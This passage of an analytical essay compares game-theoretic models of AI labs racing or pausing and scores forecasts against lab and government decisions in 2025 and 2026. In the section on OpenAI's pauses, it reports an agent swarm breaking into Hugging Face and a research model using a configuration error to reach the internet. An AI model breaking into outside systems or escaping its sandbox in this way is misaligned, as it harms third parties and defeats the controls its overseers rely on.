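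The difference disappears if A goes first and B can see its choice. If A pauses, B also pauses unless its payoff is 5, so both methods give a 0.7 probability that B pauses. A then expects 2.8 from pausing and 2 from continuing, so it should pause. B doesn't have to guess what A will do, so A doesn't need to know *q*. Banks and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in general when the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move. When the two sides choose at the same time, the methods can give different solutions.

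Adversarial risk analysis also keeps some of the information that Harsanyi accused Kadane and Larkey of throwing away. If one of B's options is better than another under every payoff that A considers possible, whatever A does, then A gives the worse option a probability of 0.

Joshi and colleagues say that adversarial risk analysis also requires less work than a Bayesian game. In a game with *n* players who choose at the same time, one player needs *n* − 1 probability distributions for the others' actions, while a Bayesian game needs *n*(*n* − 1). With five AI labs, that is 4 instead of 20. But this count can understate the work in adversarial risk analysis, because each of the 4 may depend on further distributions for a rival's payoffs and its beliefs about the other labs.

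### Where to stop

To model B's decision, A needs to know what B believes about A, which leads back to Myerson's regress. Banks and colleagues advise the analyst to continue until she has no information about the next level, then use a distribution that favours no particular value. In the example, A stopped at B's belief and used a uniform distribution for it.

The obvious objection is that the stopping point is arbitrary. Using a uniform distribution to express ignorance has different consequences at different levels of reasoning. Suppose A goes one step further and thinks B reasons about A as A has been reasoning about B. B knows that A's payoff from continuing alone is 3 and treats every belief that A might hold about B as equally likely, so B concludes that A is 1/3 likely to pause. That is too low for any type of B to pause, so A's probability that B will pause falls from 28% to 0, with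 or without the penalty.

The extra step doesn't matter in these cases, because A should continue anyway, but it does matter when B is more confident. With the penalty in place, suppose B treats every value from 0.4 to 1 as equally likely for A's belief. B concludes that A is 56% likely to pause. B then pauses if its payoff is 2 but not if it is 3, so the probability that B pauses is 0.6 instead of 0.72. A now expects 2.4 from pausing and 2.6 from continuing, so the extra step changes A's best choice from pausing to continuing, although A has learned nothing new about B.

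A also doesn't know how B makes decisions, which Banks and colleagues call "concept uncertainty". A can assign a probability to each number of reasoning steps B might take. In the two-lab game with the penalty and a more confident B, A should pause if it thinks the shorter chain of reasoning is more than about 55% likely to describe B. Rios and colleagues give a similar example, in which the defender thinks there is an 80% chance that the attacker is clever enough to analyse her decision. Otherwise, she doesn't know how he would analyse it, and she puts a probability distribution directly on what he expects her to do.

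This makes the choice of a stopping point less arbitrary only if A has evidence about how B reasons. Experiments on level-k reasoning suggest that people rarely think more than two steps ahead, but nobody has measured this for the boards of AI companies. Still, the equilibrium view offers no better way to stop, because it ends the regress by assuming common knowledge, which two secretive labs are unlikely to have. With adversarial risk analysis, A can try several stopping points and see whether its decision changes. Choosing the wrong one may also matter less than the reversal suggests. If A pauses because of the 0.72 and the right figure is 0.6, it loses only 0.2 in expected payoff.

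### Comparing the methods on one problem

In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk Management* (2011), Jason Merrick and Gregory Parnell applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and adversarial risk analysis to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found it hard to judge directly what an attacker would choose, particularly when he adapts to the defences. Modelling his decision splits the judgement into smaller parts and shows how the risk changes when the defender acts. But the example was an illustration, so it couldn't show which method best predicts real attackers.

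The National Research Council's own comparison of event trees, decision trees, optimisation and game theory is less informative because it checks each one against the council's 13 recommendations rather than applying all the methods to the same numerical problem. The council had recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent adversaries, so the methods designed to do that were bound to do well.

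Auctions allow a closer comparison, because a bidder who guesses badly loses money. Ejaz, Joshi and Joe (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, criticise the decision-theoretic approach for assuming that other bidders don't think strategically, and Bayesian games for assuming that everyone knows the distribution of bidders' values. The first criticism applies to many auction models but not to Kadane and Larkey, who would let a bidder use any evidence that her rivals think strategically. Ejaz and colleagues also cite reports that real bidders use decision-theoretic models.

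Banks and colleagues say that adversarial risk analysis and the Bayesian game give the same bid when there are two bidders and the opponent is looking for an equilibrium. With three bidders, the bids can differ, because one bidder may expect a second to bid high while thinking that the third expects the second to bid low. Similarly, among three AI labs, A might think that C will probably pause but that B expects C to continue, which would make B less likely to pause.

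Banks and colleagues also report that advice from adversarial risk analysis tends to change less than Nash equilibrium advice when estimates of the attacker's preferences are slightly wrong. This stability is useful to a defender who has to commit money, but the advice can still be based on a bad forecast.

The calculations can become very large. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, considers a defender and an attacker who each divide their resources among several targets. An exact solution takes just over a million calculations with two targets and about 10 quadrillion with five, so he develops a faster approximation. Most published examples are much simpler. The most extensive one he found came from work for a railway operator worried about pickpockets and fare evaders, whose only choice was whether to steal. Such an operator could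 compare the forecasts with the number of fare evaders its inspectors catch after each change in security. No one has that much feedback on bioterrorists or on AI labs deciding whether to pause.

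## Equilibrium models of AI races

A forecaster with little feedback on how labs and states behave can still write down what each rival wants and work out what it should do. Economists and philosophers have built models for this purpose, called race games, in which rivals trade speed of AI development against safety. In most of them, the first to build a powerful system wins a prize, safety work slows down whoever does it, and a disaster hurts everyone. The models differ in what the rivals can choose, how much they lose by coming second, and what they know about each other, and these differences can reverse the forecast.

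*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first paper to formalise a race to the bottom on safety, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues. In the model, each team chooses a safety level once. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.6 and team B has 0.5. If A takes every precaution, with a safety level of 1, it scores −0.4. B can win with a safety level of 0.8, scoring −0.3, but its system then has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger in equilibrium. Knowing more about a rival's progress can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety to give up to get ahead.

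In this model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy. Later models remove that limit, and their results differ on whether a worse disaster would slow the race.

### Deploying at a loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, models two identical states that each choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. The game ends when one of them deploys. The payoffs are:

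- for the state that deploys first, (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the other state, *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Here *V* is the value of AGI, *π* is the probability that it is safe, *D* is what a catastrophe would cost each state, *I* is the cost of deploying, and *S* is the follower's share of the prize. Tan looks for the value of AGI at which a state is indifferent between leading and following. Since (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both payoffs, it cancels out, and the threshold is

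*V* = *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

Suppose *π* is 50%, *D* is 100, *I* is 10, and the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0. The states then race to deploy once AGI is worth 20, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 60, for example, the leader expects to lose 30, but the follower expects to lose 50. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe to 200 raises the upper limit to 220 but leaves the lower limit at 20, so the states start racing at the same value even though deployment has a lower expected payoff.

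The effect is stronger if each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If each gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's a 45% chance, the threshold falls from 20 to 10. Doubling *D* then cuts the threshold to 0. Tan therefore predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, won't slow the race by itself and may speed it up.

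In that prediction, a warning shot changes how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, but it could just as easily change how likely they think one is. If both states cut their estimate of *π* from 50% to 25%, the threshold in Tan's formula doubles from 20 to 40, because the prize is less likely to materialise. So even in this model, some warning shots delay deployment.

### When a state prefers to pause

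Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically important field). In their May 2026 preprint, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win later. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and each state loses *C* in a disaster.

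If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*Δ*/*σ*))

where *Δ* is its lead and *σ* is uncertainty about the technology. Racing against a state that has paused multiplies the racer's odds of winning by *e*^*B*, where *B* is 0.15/*σ*. With *σ* at 0.1, that raises an even chance to 82%.

The authors then solve for the values of *C* at which each state changes its mind. The frontrunner pauses alongside a pausing rival if

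*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*^(−*B*))(1 − *P*) − 1

and pauses even if its rival races if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1

The laggard's thresholds have *P* in place of 1 − *P*. Together, the four thresholds divide the possibilities into four regimes. These are the values of *C* for each regime if the winner takes everything and *σ* is 0.1:

| Frontrunner's lead | Both race | Both pause or both race | Only the frontrunner pauses | Both pause |
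|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The regime in the third column is a trust problem, like the original two-lab game. In the fourth, the frontrunner is far enough ahead to be cautious, while the laggard sees taking risks as its only chance of catching up.

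Suppose both states think a disaster would be twice as bad as winning would be good, so *C* is 2. With no lead, the model predicts that either both pause or both race. With a lead of 0.1, both race, and with a lead of 0.2, only the frontrunner pauses. A forecaster would have to measure the gap between the US and China very precisely to know which outcome to expect, but the gap has no natural unit.

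The 15% is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of researchers, but note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. If the risk from racing were 5%, a joint pause between two level states could hold only if *C* were at least 2.9, so with *C* at 2 both would race.

The authors argue that a moratorium may be closer than people assume because fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters, polls, new government institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These are good evidence of growing concern, but they don't show whether any leader puts *C* above 1.6. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to check the argument about growing fear carefully.

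### One rivalry, three games

Opponents of a moratorium often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation also start from that game but, according to Tan, find that it becomes a coordination game once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue, as Roussel and colleagues summarise it, that the race is a trust dilemma because racing makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely, and that restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states.

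The two-lab game shows how these views are related. Take the version in which continuing alone is worth 5, and subtract a danger cost *d* from both labs whenever at least one of them continues. If B pauses, A gets 4 by pausing and 5 − *d* by continuing. If B continues, A gets −*d* by pausing and 2 − *d* by continuing. With *d* at 1 or less, A never has a reason to prefer a pause. Above that, A should pause if its probability that B will pause is greater than

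2 / (1 + *d*)

So A needs more than 50% confidence in B if *d* is 3, but more than 20% if *d* is 9. Greater danger first turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, and then lowers the confidence A needs in B.

But if A is certain that B will continue, *d* lowers both of A's payoffs equally and cancels out, which is Tan's cancellation effect. Tan says his model covers a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". His claim that danger can't deter the states therefore depends on a belief about the rival that he assumes from the start. If there is even a modest chance that the rival will hold back, a large enough danger makes waiting the better choice.

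| Game | Forecast | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both continue | None, until it outweighs the gain from continuing alone |
| Trust dilemma | Both pause or both continue | Each needs less trust to pause |
| Preemption | Both race to deploy | None, or faster deployment if each thinks it is the safer one |

A defender of the preemption game could reply that someone will eventually deploy, once AGI is valuable enough to justify the risk. Neither state wants to be second, so each plans to deploy a little before the other, and the deployment date moves back to Tan's lower threshold. This argument uses backward induction, and Rosenthal's examples suggest that small doubts about the other player can undo it. Whether they would here depends on how sure each state is that the other will never stop.

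### Three labs and a common rule

Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the speed of the race. In its model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, and they keep that share throughout a "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

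A lab's payoff is the probability that no catastrophe happens, multiplied by a discount for the time it takes to finish and by

*Πp* + *B*

where *B* is what the lab is worth without the prize, *Π* is a commercial prize worth three times as much, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*. The contest parameter *κ* is 0.075, so a lab that finishes a year before two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize.

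Gan looks for a Nash equilibrium in which all the labs choose the same share. The main calculation concerns the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative risk. If a single rule sets every lab's share to maximise their joint payoff, delay is worthwhile as long as a month saves more than the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. A racing lab demands far more:

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

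The first term is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds. The second is what it loses by giving its two rivals a better chance at the prize. (The 0.5 is the prize's share of the industry's total value.)

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
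| Race with *κ* halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Race with *κ* doubled | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is a scenario, not a forecast, and Gan describes it that way. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that racing labs would spend the assumed 50%. Halving or doubling *κ* gives a very different race, and nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth.

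The response to the common rule, by contrast, is a result of the model. It doesn't depend on *κ*, and it changes little with the assumed length of the race. If a full-speed takeoff lasted 9 months instead of 18, the common rule would stretch it to 63 months, and if it lasted 36, to 84. The response depends much more on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If waiting taught the labs nothing about safety, the common rule wouldn't slow them down. Gan sets the rate of this reduction so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, based on the AI Futures Project's judgement about a different policy.

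The results also depend on the 75% figure. When Gan uses 25% instead, the gap in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below about 12%, no value of *κ* produces the assumed race, because impatience and the labs' neglect of the risk to others would already push them past 50%. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. The survey questions aren't about a full-speed takeoff, so Gan has a reason to use a higher figure, but a forecaster who trusted the survey estimates couldn't use this calibration.

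Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a rule for everyone. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Whether rivals slow down or speed up in response to a small slowdown depends on how much the prize is assumed to be worth. With three labs, they slow down if it is worth more than three times *B* and speed up if it is worth less. Gan assumes that it is worth exactly three times *B*, so in the model, rivals don't respond to a very small slowdown.

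Gan also claims that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race. The Accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model each lab still gains as much from speeding up. If audits led every lab to spend 25% on safety, the labs would spend the remaining 75% on capability research, leaving nothing for customers. The risk would fall, but only to about 54%.

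This claim follows almost directly from the set-up, in which a lab can choose any research share that its safety spending leaves free. An auditor who found a serious fault might delay a training run, and a board committee might refuse to approve one, but the model includes neither possibility. Labs in the model also can't watch each other and adjust, so an agreement can't work by building trust. Gan is probably right that audits alone leave the commercial incentive intact. Testing whether audits could make a separate agreement on speed easier to keep would require a model in which labs react to what they see.

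### Capabilities a rival can't see

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Society's ability to handle AI safely advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that ability, a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. The firms care only about profits, and pausing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to others.

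The solution concept is Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current state of the race and is a best response from every possible state. If the risk of disaster is a constant *λ* per unit of time above the threshold, there are three cases:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't stay at the safe pace for good.
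- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are equilibria.
- If *λ* is higher still, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and always racing isn't.

Suppose *α* is 2 and *β* is 1. If *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and a risk of 0.3 leads to a race. If *g* is 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same risk keeps the firms at the safe pace. Faster safety research helps because a firm already allowed to advance at 0.9 gains little by advancing at 1. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast safety research is progressing, which doesn't appear in a payoff table.

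So far, each firm can see the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays secret until its release, after a fixed lag, so a firm can race unseen and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle case, where the safe pace depends on the threat of a race, the firms can sustain that pace only if the lag is short enough. With a discount rate of 3, *g* at 0.5 and a risk of 0.75, their formula gives a maximum lag of 0.27 units of time. At a risk of 0.9, the maximum rises to 0.61, because the firms have more to fear from the race that would follow. Racing together remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

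They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company. Monitoring can't have this benefit in Gan's model. But the benefit applies to monitoring that rivals can learn from, and Gan notes that the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

More transparency doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper, models two firms that cannot resume racing once they stop. Each thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop. If the firms put too low a probability on each other's rationality, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If the probability is intermediate, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In the intermediate case, detecting a rival's stop faster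 can at first make things worse, because a firm may prefer to wait until it sees its rival stop before stopping itself.

Here, which equilibria exist depends on a subjective probability about what kind of rival a firm faces. The equilibrium then determines what a rational rival does. The modeller needs a source for that probability, just as lab A needs one for its probability that B will pause.

### Explanations and policies instead of forecasts

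Modellers can reply that they never meant to predict what anyone will do. Roussel and colleagues write that their framework "does not make claims about what strategy the other player will play". Modellers can argue that a race game can explain a mechanism and show which policies would help even if its numbers are wrong.

The main cause of the extra risk from racing can depend on the assumed probability of catastrophe. Gan asks how much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule comes from the contest for the prize, and how much from labs ignoring the risk they impose on one another. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it second closes only 39%, because the two causes multiply each other. The average is 65%. If the probability is 25%, the average falls to 44%, and the neglected risk becomes the larger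 cause.

Comparing policies works better when different models agree. They do agree that a smaller prize for winning slows the race:

- In the example from Tan's model, giving the follower a quarter of the prize doubles the threshold for deployment from 20 to 40.
- In Roussel and colleagues' model, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost of disaster at which two level states can sustain a joint pause, from 1.6 to 0.8.
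- In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the industry's value cuts research from 50% to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%.

Because all these modellers assume that rivals race for the prize, their agreement isn't three independent pieces of evidence. But it holds across different players, choices and solution concepts, so a forecaster can reasonably expect prize-sharing to push in that direction. The models disagree about greater danger, which encourages a pause in some and has no effect in Tan's. They also disagree about monitoring, which helps in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, can hurt in *Racing to the Precipice*, and in Tan's account makes the early race less intense but may set off a sprint at the end.

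A policy comparison is also a conditional forecast, so it can fail when people don't respond as the model assumes. This happened with the harsher penalty in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Labs and states may respond more carefully than those players did, but the modellers would have to show that.

The forecaster can still use the models if she assigns a probability to each game. Suppose she thinks the labs are 40% likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, 20% likely to be in a preemption race, and 40% likely to be in a trust dilemma. If she expects no pause in the first two games and gives a pause a 50% chance in the third, her overall probability of a pause is 20%. A prize-sharing agreement that turned the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma would raise it to 40%, if the labs' trust in each other stayed the same.

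## What labs and governments did in 2025 and 2026

A forecaster who spreads her probability over several race games needs events to show whether she spread it well. Some came in 2026, when OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model, and the US government turned down calls for a slowdown. Others had published forecasts of such choices beforehand, some as probabilities and some as arguments from incentives.

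### Forecasts made in advance

Metaculus gave a 2.5% chance of a pause in all large training runs before 2026, and a 10% chance that at least three labs would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities by then. The market that Solflare showed at 13% in June 2026 is run by Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events. Under the terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, a pause in work on a single model is enough for the market to resolve yes.

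| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab announces a pause in all large training runs before 2026 | 2.5% | No | 0.0006 |
| Three or more labs jointly commit to constraining capabilities before 2026 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| One of four companies pauses any AI research for safety before 2027 | 13% | Yes, on a plain reading | 0.76 |
| Anthropic pauses training by the end of October 2026 | 40% | Disputed | 0.36 or 0.16 |

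The forecasts for 2025 were very accurate, but they were easy to make. A similar question by the Metaculus users jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) had resolved No for all three companies at the end of 2024, and someone who always answered 0% would have had a perfect score up to then.

OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 seems to meet Kalshi's terms, so the market's 13% scores badly as a forecast. The price was never very informative. According to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*, the market stood at 10% in early June, and traders had bet $4 on it in the previous 24 hours. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* notes that The New York Times has to confirm the outcome, so traders are in effect betting on whether the paper will publish a certain kind of article. It also quotes a trader who complained in January that the question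 was "so weird" because companies routinely pause development over safety concerns. If the trader is right, the probability of some pause was close to 100% all along, and the 13% mostly reflected doubts about what would count.

On the three questions with fairly clear answers, the direct forecasts have an average score of 0.26. Someone who answered 0% each time, on the assumption that a lab gets 5 by continuing alone, would average 0.33, while someone who always answered 33% would average 0.22. Three questions are too few to rank the methods, particularly when a single question decides the result.

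Policymakers would learn more from conditional forecasts, but these are even harder to check. Metaculus forecasters estimated the chance that a developer would pause training over a dangerous capability. They gave 3% if a language model passed a test of autonomous replication (copying itself and surviving without human help) before 2025, and 1% if none did. No model passed, so Metaculus annulled the 3% forecast, and we can't tell whether the forecasters were right that such a result would triple the chance of a pause.

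Arguments from incentives rarely included a probability. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 15 September 2026, describes the labs as in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. The council's summary of the piece says that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Nobody can score that forecast, because "unlikely" might mean 5% or 40%, and a slowdown might mean anything from a two-week stop to a lasting cut in speed.

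Martin's description fits the trust dilemma, since assurance is useless in a prisoner's dilemma. The label matters because a slowdown is one of the equilibria in a trust dilemma.

### OpenAI's pauses after two incidents

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on the models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while continuing smaller-scale training.

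OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October, having paused it in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the pause lasted 11 days.

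If the lone continuer's payoff is 5, a forecaster would have put the probability of a pause at 0 both times. In the original game, she would have needed to know what OpenAI expected of its rivals. But OpenAI probably faced a different choice from the one in either table. It had found a hole in its defences and had to decide whether to keep training while it fixed the problem. Suppose a short pause lowers a lab's payoff by 1 and another escape would lower it by 20. The pause is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of an escape by more than 5 percentage points. The rival's choice matters only if it changes how much the lab loses by pausing, and over two weeks it may not make much difference.

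Labs' track record was a poor guide to their choices in August but a good one in September. Before the summer, no lab was publicly known to have stopped its main training because its own agents had attacked someone. A forecaster who initially gave Pause and Continue equal weights, and updated them as in fictitious play, would have started September with a two-thirds probability that OpenAI would pause after another serious incident. She could also have guessed that the pause would be short.

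The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, so OpenAI would have lost only 7% of the year even if it had stopped all its training on those days. The repairs may slow it more than the pauses did, because their effects continue after training resumes. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and that its new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

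OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision cost OpenAI sales but may not have slowed its research, since a lab can keep using a model internally without selling it. A forecaster who counts every withheld release as a pause will overestimate how often labs slow down.

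Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the pauses achieved. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

### Anthropic and its lead

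In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public but non-binding safety commitments. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), Anthropic would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous research and development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is close to what a player should do in a race game. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frontrunner that is far enough ahead pauses even if its rival races, and one that is only slightly ahead may not. Dropping a public commitment to pause also makes more sense if Anthropic thought the lone continuer gets 5, because the commitment then gives a rival no reason to pause too.

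Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and delayed pre-training in November. A forecaster who considered the policy and the payoffs together would have expected no lab to delay unilaterally while the labs were only a few months apart.

Strictly speaking, Anthropic broke no rule, because it had withdrawn a promise to pause without promising to continue, and "significant lead" is vague enough to cover most situations. Traders seem to have understood this, since 24/7 Wall St. reported in October, eight months after the policy changed, that they put the chance of a pause at 40%. They may have given more weight to Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, than to the policy, because the essay was more recent and he had signed it himself.

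Outsiders can check investors' reactions more easily than any other part of Anthropic's payoff. Martin argued that the market's response was a strong incentive against slowing down, because AI stocks had fallen after the calls for restraint and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reported in late October that the listing could value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so the company had a great deal to lose.

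But the filing for that listing disclosed the delay, and investors bought the shares anyway. On the first day of trading, Nasdaq's early indications were $100 to $101 a share, about 20% above the $83 issue price, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. Many other things affect a share price, and the issue price may already have allowed for the delay. Still, a modeller who set the payoff for pausing alone at 0 because they expected shareholders to revolt should now raise it.

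A six-week delay is about 12% of a year, longer than OpenAI's two pauses combined. It may slow Anthropic very little in the long run if the company starts in January and runs the same programme faster, with better chips or algorithms.

### Endorsing a slower pace

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, according to Aditya Sinha's column in The New Indian Express. Every frontier lab would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, under a waiver from competition law. The US would then seek to coordinate with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and going as far as a full pause.

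A lab always gains when its rival pauses, so the quick endorsements from OpenAI, Google and xAI fit both versions of the two-lab game, and a forecaster couldn't use them to tell which one the labs were in. Whether anyone named a speed would have been a better test. Sinha notes that nobody did, and concludes that the endorsements "cost nothing".

That is a little too harsh. Martin reports that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing, which is a real sacrifice if he meant it. But Sinha has other evidence of a gap between words and conduct. He writes that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each phoned the president to stop a proposed industry regulator. A few weeks later Musk posted "Dario is right."

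The record on joint commitments also pointed towards caution. Metaculus had put the chance that three labs would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities at 10%, and the question resolved No at the end of 2025. After the essay, the labs took up only its first step, the evaluators, which limits speed the least.

OpenAI paused training in September to deal with an incident and resumed once it had made repairs. It didn't wait for a rival to slow down or for the labs to agree on a limit. The pause can easily be mistaken for a promise kept because it began eight days after the essay appeared. One question on Manifold, a market where people bet with play money, counts only concrete actions, such as halting the training of specific models or delaying a release, and excludes statements about "prioritizing safety". But it doesn't distinguish a stop for repairs from a decision to go more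 slowly, and a forecaster interested in the race needs that distinction too.

Kim argued in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that no one wanted to be the first to ease up. Two months later Anthropic eased up first, at least for six weeks. The prediction from incentives was roughly right about the industry but wrong about Anthropic, the company a forecaster at a rival lab would have cared most about.

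### Washington and Beijing

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states race if neither fears a disaster much more than it values winning. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours of Amodei's essay, according to Sinha, and had said in Ireland that "Whoever wins AI, wins." Taken literally, these remarks imply that the harm from a disaster is near 0 and the winner's advantage is at its maximum, so the model predicts a race whatever the size of the American lead.

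The prediction was correct. On 29 September the president backed the voluntary White House Accord instead of a slowdown. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they didn't agree on a common auditor, a single testing method or the limit on speed that Gan found missing.

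This success is only weak evidence for the model, because anyone who heard the president call the danger a hoax could have guessed that he wouldn't order a slowdown. *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter by a supporter of AI progress, gives several reasons for doubting that government would do much to delay AI, including the economic benefits, polarisation in Washington and competition with China, without using an equilibrium model.

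The record of past policy was less clear, and a forecaster would be unwise to treat the refusal as permanent. In June the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release, though the law firm Crowell & Moring thought that he had since gone in the other direction. The firm's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) also describes a new federal "Super Intelligence Force", which is to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. The Accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

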